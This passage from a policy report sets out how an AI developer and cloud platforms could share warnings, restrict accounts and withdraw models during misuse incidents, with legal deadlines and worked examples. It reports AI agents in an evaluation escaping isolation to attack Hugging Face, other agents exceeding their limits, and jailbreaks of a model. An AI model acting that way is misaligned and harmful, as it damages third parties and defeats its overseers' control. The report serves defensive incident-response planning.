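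A newer White House task force may fill some of the gap. On 12 November it discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, noted that the administration had left CISA out of its public discussions of the group, and experts warned that this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators. A company that has told either CISA or the White House about a threat therefore shouldn't assume that the other knows.

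*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends a single government coordinator. Without one, the companies should at least agree on which government office to tell first and who will contact it. Otherwise a warning may reach officials by chance, as Amazon's reportedly did in June.

### Two late disclosures

Warnings arrived late in two incidents in the summer of 2026, each in a different way. In one, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part.

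OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim went public. Until then it had no known incident to announce, so a rule requiring prompt reporting of known incidents would not have helped. The missing step was for developers to search their own records. Each major developer could have done this and replied if Hugging Face had been able to send them all the times of the attack and the network addresses involved. On the illustrative scale, a credible report from a victim justifies level 1, which requires the companies to make this kind of search. Whether a search would have avoided the full four-day delay depends on what OpenAI's logs contained and whether Hugging Face had usable details to send.

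The other incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. A better search wouldn't have shortened this delay, because OpenAI already knew about the incident. OpenAI may have spent some of that time establishing what had happened, which is a good reason to send an incomplete first notice and correct it later.

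Channel NewsAsia reported that OpenAI and other AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose other incidents in which agents had escaped their limits, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found them. Each company judges how embarrassing its own incident is and whether to report it, so a joint scheme needs a deadline that doesn't depend on that judgement. One workable rule would require each party to notify the others within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect an incident that could affect their channels.

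### Legal reporting deadlines

Several laws set deadlines for telling the authorities. They differ widely in length, and each applies only to certain companies and certain events.

| Rule | Who must report | First deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
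| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | A state office for AI oversight |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that have signed the code and whose models pose systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US rule on critical infrastructure, not yet in force | Most companies in 16 sectors, except many small ones | 72 hours for a serious cyber incident; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA |

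Under SB 53, a model is a frontier model if its developer used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train it. The EU code sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the type of harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the incident continues, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks, and it files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

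This staged approach answers one of the Frontier Model Forum's objections to short deadlines, that companies can't analyse the causes of an incident in a few days. A first report can be brief if everyone understands that a fuller one will follow.

The fourth rule in the table would implement a 2022 law on cyber incidents. According to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, CISA had sent it to other agencies for review by 1 October 2026, and it will probably take effect in early 2027. It covers the information technology sector, but it applies to companies whose own systems suffer a serious incident. In an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it would apply to the victim, while the developer whose model carried out the attack might have nothing to report if its own systems were unharmed.

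The first three rules apply to developers. Selling another company's model doesn't in itself give a platform these reporting duties, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models and may have duties for those. This can delay reporting when the platform sees the evidence first. If a platform discovers an incident and takes ten days to tell the developer, 25 days could pass before the developer's deadline in California, because the state's 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident. The contract between them should limit this delay by giving the platform its own deadline for telling the developer, and 24 hours would fit even New York's rule.

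Many of the events a joint scheme handles don't meet the legal definitions of an incident. SB 53's critical safety incidents mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, with a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. Twelve flags on three accounts fall far short of that. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 probably did too, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents' attack on Hugging Face qualifies. A serious cyberattack would fit the EU code's definition more easily. If the code's five-day deadline applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July.

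Broader definitions would bring in more incidents, but vague ones can lead to both too many reports and too few, according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Companies may over-report because they fear penalties for leaving something out, or under-report because they fear that a report outside the definition won't have legal protection. A private agreement can set a much lower threshold for reporting than the law, since a mistaken notice to two business partners does less damage than a mistaken accusation in a government file.

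### Antitrust, privacy and liability

Lawyers at all three companies will probably object to the notice in the running case. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and these companies compete to sell the same model. A level 2 declaration calls for them to refuse service to the same customer at the same time, which could look like a boycott if the customer is a rival or an inconvenient critic. The companies can lower this risk by recording the safety evidence, restricting only what the evidence justifies and offering the customer an appeal. They should never discuss prices or sales when they meet about a threat level.

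The card code in the notice is still personal data under European law, because each platform can link it to a person. The companies would need a lawful reason to share it, and preventing fraud or protecting networks could qualify. They should also delete the codes of customers they clear.

A company can be liable for acting on a notice or for failing to act. It may face a claim for breach of contract if it wrongly cuts off a hospital, and if it ignores a notice, there is a written record that it knew about the danger. Without protection from liability, a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company never receive the notice.

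In the United States, the main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to Mondaq, it shields companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share defensive measures and *cyber threat indicators* (technical information about attacks). The law also protects the confidentiality of what companies share and limits its use in regulatory enforcement. It creates no duty to act on a warning, which helps with the lawyer's worry, but a joint threat level is designed to create that duty by contract.

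The law covers AI misuse imperfectly. Congress wrote it to protect information systems, so a notice about an attack on a firewall has a good chance of qualifying, but one about a customer who wants help with a biological weapon probably does not. The law also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service, which is how some misuse of AI first appears. Companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat, and the antitrust protection doesn't extend to exchanging customer lists. A company could easily defend sharing one suspect's card code, but it would be much harder to defend routinely exchanging codes for thousands of customers with a flag or two, which is another reason to share only the accounts with the most flags.

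The protection may also expire soon. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress has extended the 2015 law only until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. On 1 November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep that provision, but the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version of the bill. CNAS (2026) wrote in March that the administration's approach to AI threats, including the planned AI-ISAC, relied heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the law makes possible.

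A developer and its platforms shouldn't make their scheme depend on that vote. They can agree now on confidentiality, permitted uses and limits on claims against one another. Their customer terms can also explain that they may share limited account data to investigate serious misuse. A contract can't exempt them from antitrust law or stop an outsider from suing. If the 2015 law lapses, they may have to send less in each notice until Congress restores it. They could still exchange descriptions of techniques and the results of tests on their own models, since neither identifies a customer.

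## Acting at each level and standing down

The notice in the running case gives three companies two hours to restrict one account each. Restricting those accounts may not be enough if the actor can open new ones, and may be excessive if he turns out to be an authorised tester. The companies need a range of measures and should prefer those they can easily undo.

### From closer monitoring to withdrawal

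The list below is based on *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for restricting AI models that prove dangerous after release. It sorts the measures into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, removal of capabilities or features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. Developers can combine these measures, for example by keeping a model available to hospitals and moving everyone else to an older one.

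CNAS proposes a shorter list of responses to jailbreaks: patch the jailbreak, correct the safeguards more broadly, allow access only to people with verified identities, or cut off public access. None of these targets a single account. That makes sense for a jailbreak anyone might use, but in the running case the companies already know which three accounts to restrict. CNAS also suggests that the government help likely targets strengthen their defences.

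The speeds in the table are illustrative and assume that the companies have prepared.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | Speed | Who suffers from a mistake | How an abuser may respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Whoever stores the traffic | Hours | Customers whose prompts reviewers read | Move to a channel that stores less |
| Stricter classifier | The developer, with any platform that runs the model | Hours to change a setting, weeks to train a new classifier | Programmers and security staff | Reword requests, or find a channel with the old version |
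| Rate limit | Whoever operates the service | Minutes | Customers with heavy automated use | Spread requests over more accounts and channels |
| Account suspension | Whoever controls the account | Minutes | One customer, who may be the victim of a theft | Open an account elsewhere or steal a key |
| Removal of a feature | Whoever runs the feature | Hours to days | Customers whose software needs it | Build a substitute, or use a channel that still has it |
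| Verified users only | The developer checks users, and the platform enforces the limit | Hours with an existing list, weeks without one | Honest users whom nobody has verified | Steal a verified user's credentials on any channel |
| Fallback to a weaker model | The developer and platforms | Minutes if customers have prepared, days if not | Customers who need the stronger model | Use the stronger model where it is still on sale |
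| Withdrawal | The developer and every platform that runs a copy | Hours | Every customer | Find a reseller that still offers it, or use another developer's model |

Closer monitoring is the only one of these measures that an abuser might not notice. *Deployment Corrections* points out that security teams sometimes leave an attacker alone for a while to learn who he is and what he wants. Waiting like this suits level 1 but becomes hard to justify once an attack looks close to succeeding.

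Anthropic can make its classifiers stricter by widening their safety margin, but this affects far more people. In the earlier example, a classifier caught 99% of 100 malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 0.1% of about 10 million harmless ones. If a wider margin raised these figures to 99.9% and 0.5%, the classifier would stop about one more malicious session and block about 40,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if someone might have used that one session to shut down a power grid, but not as a routine precaution.

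Restricting only suspicious accounts disrupts much less legitimate work than restricting everyone. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was trained so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. An innocent customer flagged by mistake would lose some help with security work but keep the rest of the service. Astra's safeguards can also pause or stop activity inside Bedrock, according to HKU SPACE's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, a copy of AWS's launch post. But if OpenAI rated a customer as high risk on its own service, the rating would help on Bedrock only if the companies shared it.

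The same safeguard can also do more damage on one channel than on another. When OpenAI's monitoring pauses an Astra task because the model may be exceeding its authority, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A false alarm would therefore be more disruptive for companies that have built Astra into their own software than for ChatGPT users.

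Companies have to divide rate limits among the channels. To hold an actor to 60 requests an hour, three companies would each have to set a limit of 20. If each set its limit at 60, the actor could send 180. Such limits would have slowed GTG-1002, which sent several requests per second at its peak. They would probably not affect the actor in the running case, who collected only 12 flags in a month.

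Anthropic promised in June to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. These commitments are useful, but "immediately" means once Anthropic has confirmed the severity, and it set no deadline for confirming it. A provisional level covers the time before confirmation. OpenAI also has a 24-hour response programme, so at least two developers should have someone on duty to take a platform's call.

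### From notice to suspension

Platforms already have procedures for suspending customers. In November 2025, Microsoft described its procedure for OpenAI's models on Azure. Its systems score each customer's use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. If a review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually offers a chance to explain or fix the problem. It may suspend or terminate access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or recurring.

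AWS also starts with an email to Bedrock customers. In its general guidance on abuse notices, AWS tells customers to reply and explain what they have done to stop the activity or why they disagree. If they miss a deadline stated in the notice, AWS may act against their resources or suspend their account.

The abuse notice includes the report that AWS received, sometimes with extracts from logs. This is fair, since the customer needs to know what the complaint is about. But if the developer in the running case sent its level 2 notice through the ordinary abuse channel, AWS might forward it to the suspect, so the companies need a separate route.

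Neither procedure can meet a two-hour deadline if the customer first gets time to answer. Microsoft can skip that step for severe abuse, and AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer for breaking its terms. But in the running case, there is only a 30% chance that the customer has done anything wrong, so each company needs customer terms that let it briefly restrict a customer on reasonable suspicion.

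The restriction should also be narrow. A hospital may manage without one AI model for a day, but it could be in serious trouble if its cloud provider suspended everything else it runs there. If an attacker stole the account's credentials, replacing them may be enough. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* covers attackers who use Bedrock through accounts they have taken over, and notes that these attackers don't usually turn on prompt logging.

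Removing a feature is a less targeted measure. *Deployment Corrections* suggests limiting the tools a model can use, how much text it can process at once, and how long a session lasts. These limits would hinder someone who relies on the developer's own tools, but they would have done less against GTG-1002, whose operators used their own program to run the attack.

### Access for verified users

Companies can also reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised on 6 October 2026, relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on its Mythos models and on recent Opus and Sonnet models for such people. It has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks on systems, and allows each up to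 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing power grids, interbank transfers and similar systems, and allows up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews applications for this last tier with the US government.

The terms depend on the channel.

| Channel | Tiers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | All | An administrator assigns access to a separate workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | All | The customer links its AWS account to Anthropic |
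| Amazon Bedrock | All | For now, the organisation needs an exemption from data retention |
| Microsoft Foundry | All | The customer deploys a Claude model and links its subscription |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | All | The customer links its project and turns on data sharing with Anthropic |
| Other companies' products built on Claude | Defense and Red Team | The customer applies through a link from that company |

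On Bedrock, only customers who are exempt from data retention can join the programme, although Anthropic generally requires members to accept retention. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock can't yet support the human review of automated flags that the programme normally requires. AWS does review flagged Fable traffic, but the programme covers other models, which may be why that review isn't enough. Anthropic plans to admit more Bedrock customers through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

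If the companies limited advanced security work to verified users in an emergency, these differences would cause many honest Bedrock customers to lose access while similar customers on Foundry kept it. The companies also couldn't verify the remaining customers in time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has caused it to miss the second target. An approved customer then waits about five business days for Mythos on a cloud platform. Companies that want to use this measure therefore have to build the list of verified users while the threat level is still routine.

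The programme also helps with joint detection. Members link their cloud accounts to a single Anthropic organisation, so Anthropic can recognise the same customer on several channels without comparing payment cards. The actor in the running case would be unlikely to link its accounts voluntarily, but the links make it easier to rule out honest testers.

Attackers could still steal a verified user's access. In a hypothetical case in *Deployment Corrections*, a company considers keeping its model open to approved customers during an attack, but withdraws it completely because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. Anthropic reduces the risk by requiring members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will not allow long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. One group of thieves described earlier used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a seven-day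 key would have cut them off much sooner.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak. Customers enrol with OpenAI and can then use its less restricted security models through Bedrock, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). The developer decides who qualifies and the platform supplies the model. This division is sensible if the developer promptly tells the platform when it withdraws a customer's approval.

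OpenAI also used Daybreak to release Astra in stages. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in the programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Access for advanced security work was narrower and began with a small group of testers. The model became generally available on Bedrock later that month, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

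Many paying users were annoyed at having to wait, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within hours for the "messy rollout", according to the technology site TechRadar. Security staff had a more serious complaint. Many already faced high refusal rates from leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. Limiting access to verified users does some harm even when it works as intended, because defenders can be attacked while they are still applying for access.

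### Fallbacks and withdrawal

If restrictions can't contain the danger, the developer can move customers to a weaker model. Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The developer has to check that the older model doesn't have the same flaw. When this is unclear, *Deployment Corrections* allows for withdrawing earlier versions too. Customers also have to check that their software works with the replacement, since a prompt that fits in one model's context window may be too long for another's.

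If lives depend on a service, its fallback might be ordinary software or a human operator. The developer and the customer should agree on the fallback in advance, and the developer should keep a list of such customers so it can contact them first.

Models have become harder to withdraw as customers have come to depend on them. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to rely on it. *Deployment Corrections* warned in 2023 that companies might become less willing to withdraw models once other products depended on them. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after release, but under a government order.

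### The first day at level 2

The running case now reaches the point where the developer has sent its notice. The times in this timetable are illustrative.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer declares a provisional level 2 and sends the notice |
| 1 | Both platforms have acknowledged it; the developer phones any that haven't |
| 2 | The notice's deadline for each company to restrict its account and preserve its records |
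| 4 | The restriction is working on all three channels, including any that missed the first deadline |
| 12 | Each company has described its four flagged requests by technique |
| 24 | The companies review the evidence and decide whether to continue |

The two hours between the first deadline and hour 4 are for testing the block and following up with any company that missed the deadline. Testing matters because a block may not cover every route to the model. When Fable 5 returned in July, one Bedrock routing option worked while another failed, and a restriction could likewise work on some routes but not others.

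Suppose the descriptions at hour 12 fit together. The actor asked the developer's service about scanning a particular brand of firewall, asked platform A about exploiting it, and asked platform B about stealing passwords from it. A reviewer at the developer repeats the steps against a test firewall and gets a working attack. This verifies what the technique can do, but an authorised tester might have taken the same steps.

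Each company therefore asks its customer for proof of permission. At hour 20 he sends platform A a letter from a manufacturer, whose security team says that it is forged. If a forged letter is 20 times likelier from an attacker than from an innocent customer, the odds of misuse rise from 3 to 7 to

$$\frac{3}{7} \times 20 \approx 8.6$$

This makes the probability about 90%. At the hour 24 review, platform A confirms the level, which becomes an ordinary level 2. The companies close the three accounts, warn the manufacturer and search for other accounts that used the same technique. They leave the model on sale.

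### If platform B is 12 hours late

Suppose that nobody at platform B reads the notice in time, so the platform restricts the actor's account at hour 16 instead of hour 4. Locked out of two channels, the actor moves all his work to the third. He also knows that someone has noticed him, so he has reason to hurry.

Twelve hours is a long time in such an attack. In the GTG-1002 example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a vulnerability, so in 12 hours the actor could exploit three to 12 more, even working on one at a time. The companies that acted promptly have inconvenienced a customer who might have been innocent, for very little gain in safety.

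Platform B may also lose evidence, because its first flagged request could reach the 30-day deletion limit before anyone reads the notice. The reviewers would then have an incomplete sequence at hour 24.

The other two companies could wait and restrict all three accounts together. This avoids warning the actor early but lets him keep using all three in the meantime, so it makes sense only if platform B can promise to act by a set time and the others can watch what he does. A better safeguard would be for a platform's own system to block the listed accounts automatically for a few hours if the platform hasn't acknowledged a notice by hour 1. That would give the developer some power over the platform's customers, so the contract should limit how many accounts a notice can list and how long the block can last.

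### Lowering the level

Like current US terrorism alerts, Levels 1 and 2 expire unless someone renews them, but the companies still need to know whether the danger has passed.

If the cause was a jailbreak, they can test the fix. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. To be 95% confident that a technique succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts, a tester needs 299 failures in a row, because

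$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

Someone other than the developer should repeat the test on each channel and also try variations of the technique.

If the cause was an attacker, the companies have to judge from his absence. Silence from closed accounts proves nothing, so they need to look for the same technique on new ones. The actor in the running case produced 12 flags in 30 days, or 0.4 a day. If he carried on at that rate under a new name, with flags arriving at random, the chance of seeing none would be

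$$e^{-0.4 \times 3} \approx 30\% \text{ after 3 days}, \qquad e^{-0.4 \times 14} \approx 0.4\% \text{ after 14 days}$$

Three quiet days therefore mean little, while 14 are fairly reassuring, though less so if the attacker has slowed down, changed technique or moved to another developer's model. The companies should therefore go from level 2 to level 1 before they return to routine.

Withdrawn models need to pass a more demanding test before they return. *Deployment Corrections* calls for an extremely high bar before a developer redeploys a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with outside testers involved if possible. It describes vaccine trials as a possible guide. When a volunteer falls ill, a company can pause the trial while an independent board investigates and recommends whether to restart, stay stopped or restart slowly with more tests, and regulators then review the recommendation.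 AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials, so a scheme that required every platform's consent could take a long time to restore a model. It would be simpler to let the developer approve the return and each platform decide whether to wait longer.

The return can also happen in stages, as Fable 5's did. OpenAI also resumed its own research in stages after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It paused the use of its leading models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then examined the remaining workloads one by one. A developer could reopen a withdrawn model to verified users first, then to ordinary customers without the riskiest features, and restore those features last. Each stage should last long enough for a problem to show up, and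 the companies should agree beforehand on what would send them back a stage.

### Appeals and compensation

An innocent customer needs a quick way to get access back. In the running case, the companies mustn't tell the customer that he is under suspicion elsewhere, so he can't be expected to file three appeals. Each company should pass the result of an appeal to the others, which should review their own restrictions the same day. Otherwise a tester who had proved his innocence to platform A could remain locked out of platform B.

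The person who hears the appeal shouldn't be the one who imposed the restriction. The customer should learn which account and what kind of activity caused concern, but not how the classifier works. When a case remains uncertain, the companies could restore ordinary use while keeping the stricter refusals for a few weeks.

Compensation makes mistakes easier to bear and affects how companies behave. Suppose a customer spends $1,000 a day on the model and loses three days, and the agreed credit is the full $3,000. If 70% of customers restricted on this kind of evidence are innocent, the average restriction costs $2,100 in credits. The platform would be slow to follow the developer's notices if it paid all of this, and the developer would be slow to send them if it did. Splitting the cost would limit both delays, and a company that missed its deadline could pay a larger share.

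A credit won't cover the losses of a business that had to close for three days. *Deployment Corrections* suggests offering different remedies to different groups, such as future credits for individual subscribers and money for commercial customers. It also mentions the mutual insurance clubs that shipowners use to pool large losses. AI companies could set up something similar for withdrawals, but careless members would have to pay more so that careful ones don't subsidise them.

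### Exercises and measures of performance

The companies can't know whether a timetable is realistic until they have tried it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks areas of work in AI security with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Coordinated frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. That seems about right for a joint exercise, which won't stop an attacker by itself but takes little more than a few people's time.

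The companies could each create a test account with the same invented card code and send a real notice about it. They should hold some exercises at night or at weekends, without warning the duty officers. *Deployment Corrections* describes another invented case, in which a model begins to misbehave after midnight while the chief executive and head of security are asleep. The leader of the duty team shuts it down on the authority of the company's playbook. An exercise would show whether real duty officers believed they had that authority.

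Some exercises should involve an innocent customer, so that staff also practise lifting restrictions. Others could include a platform that doesn't respond or a notice that contains a mistake.

The companies can then measure how long each step takes.

| Measure | Start and end | On time | Platform B late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notify | From the notice to the last acknowledgement | 1 hour | Up to 16 hours |
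| Time to restrict | From the notice to the last working restriction | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Time to confirm | From the notice to a decision on verified evidence | 24 hours | 24 hours or more |

They should record when the last company finishes, not the average time. If two companies finish at hour 4 and one at hour 16, the average is 8 hours, but the attacker has had access for 16. They should also measure how long it takes to restore an innocent customer's access, or the staff will get faster only at imposing restrictions.

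If the companies restrict accounts whenever the probability of misuse is 30%, about 70% of those restrictions will be false alarms. They accepted that rate when they set the threshold, so a target of 5% false alarms would contradict it. It is more useful to compare the probabilities they stated with the results. Of 100 restrictions imposed at 30%, about 30 should prove justified. If only five do, the estimates are far too high. The companies should also count attacks they discover too late, because they could eliminate false alarms by never acting.

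### Contract terms

Before an emergency, the companies should settle who has authority and who pays. *Deployment Corrections* recommends a clause in the customer's contract that protects a developer when it restricts or withdraws a model, along with a requirement for fallbacks in safety-critical uses. It also proposes that developers and cloud providers write a shared playbook. For each kind of incident, the playbook would list what information each company has, which measures it can take, what it is responsible for and when it must inform the other.

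Contracts that promise uninterrupted service need an exception for safety withdrawals. A guarantee that a model will be available 99.9% of the time allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Withdrawing the model for longer would breach the contract even if the withdrawal was justified, which would put the developer under pressure to bring back a dangerous model. Customers will reasonably want limits on the exception, such as a declared threat level, a written reason and an expiry or review date, so that a company can't relabel an ordinary breakdown as a safety measure.

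A platform that runs its own copy of a model should have to follow the developer's decision to restrict or withdraw it. This matters most on Bedrock, where Anthropic can't switch the model off directly. The platform's contracts with resellers have to impose the same duty, or the model will remain available through a reseller that was never notified.

If a platform thinks the developer is wrong, the contract could still require it to carry out a temporary restriction first and dispute it afterwards. The platform would receive compensation if an independent reviewer found that the developer had no reasonable grounds for the restriction.
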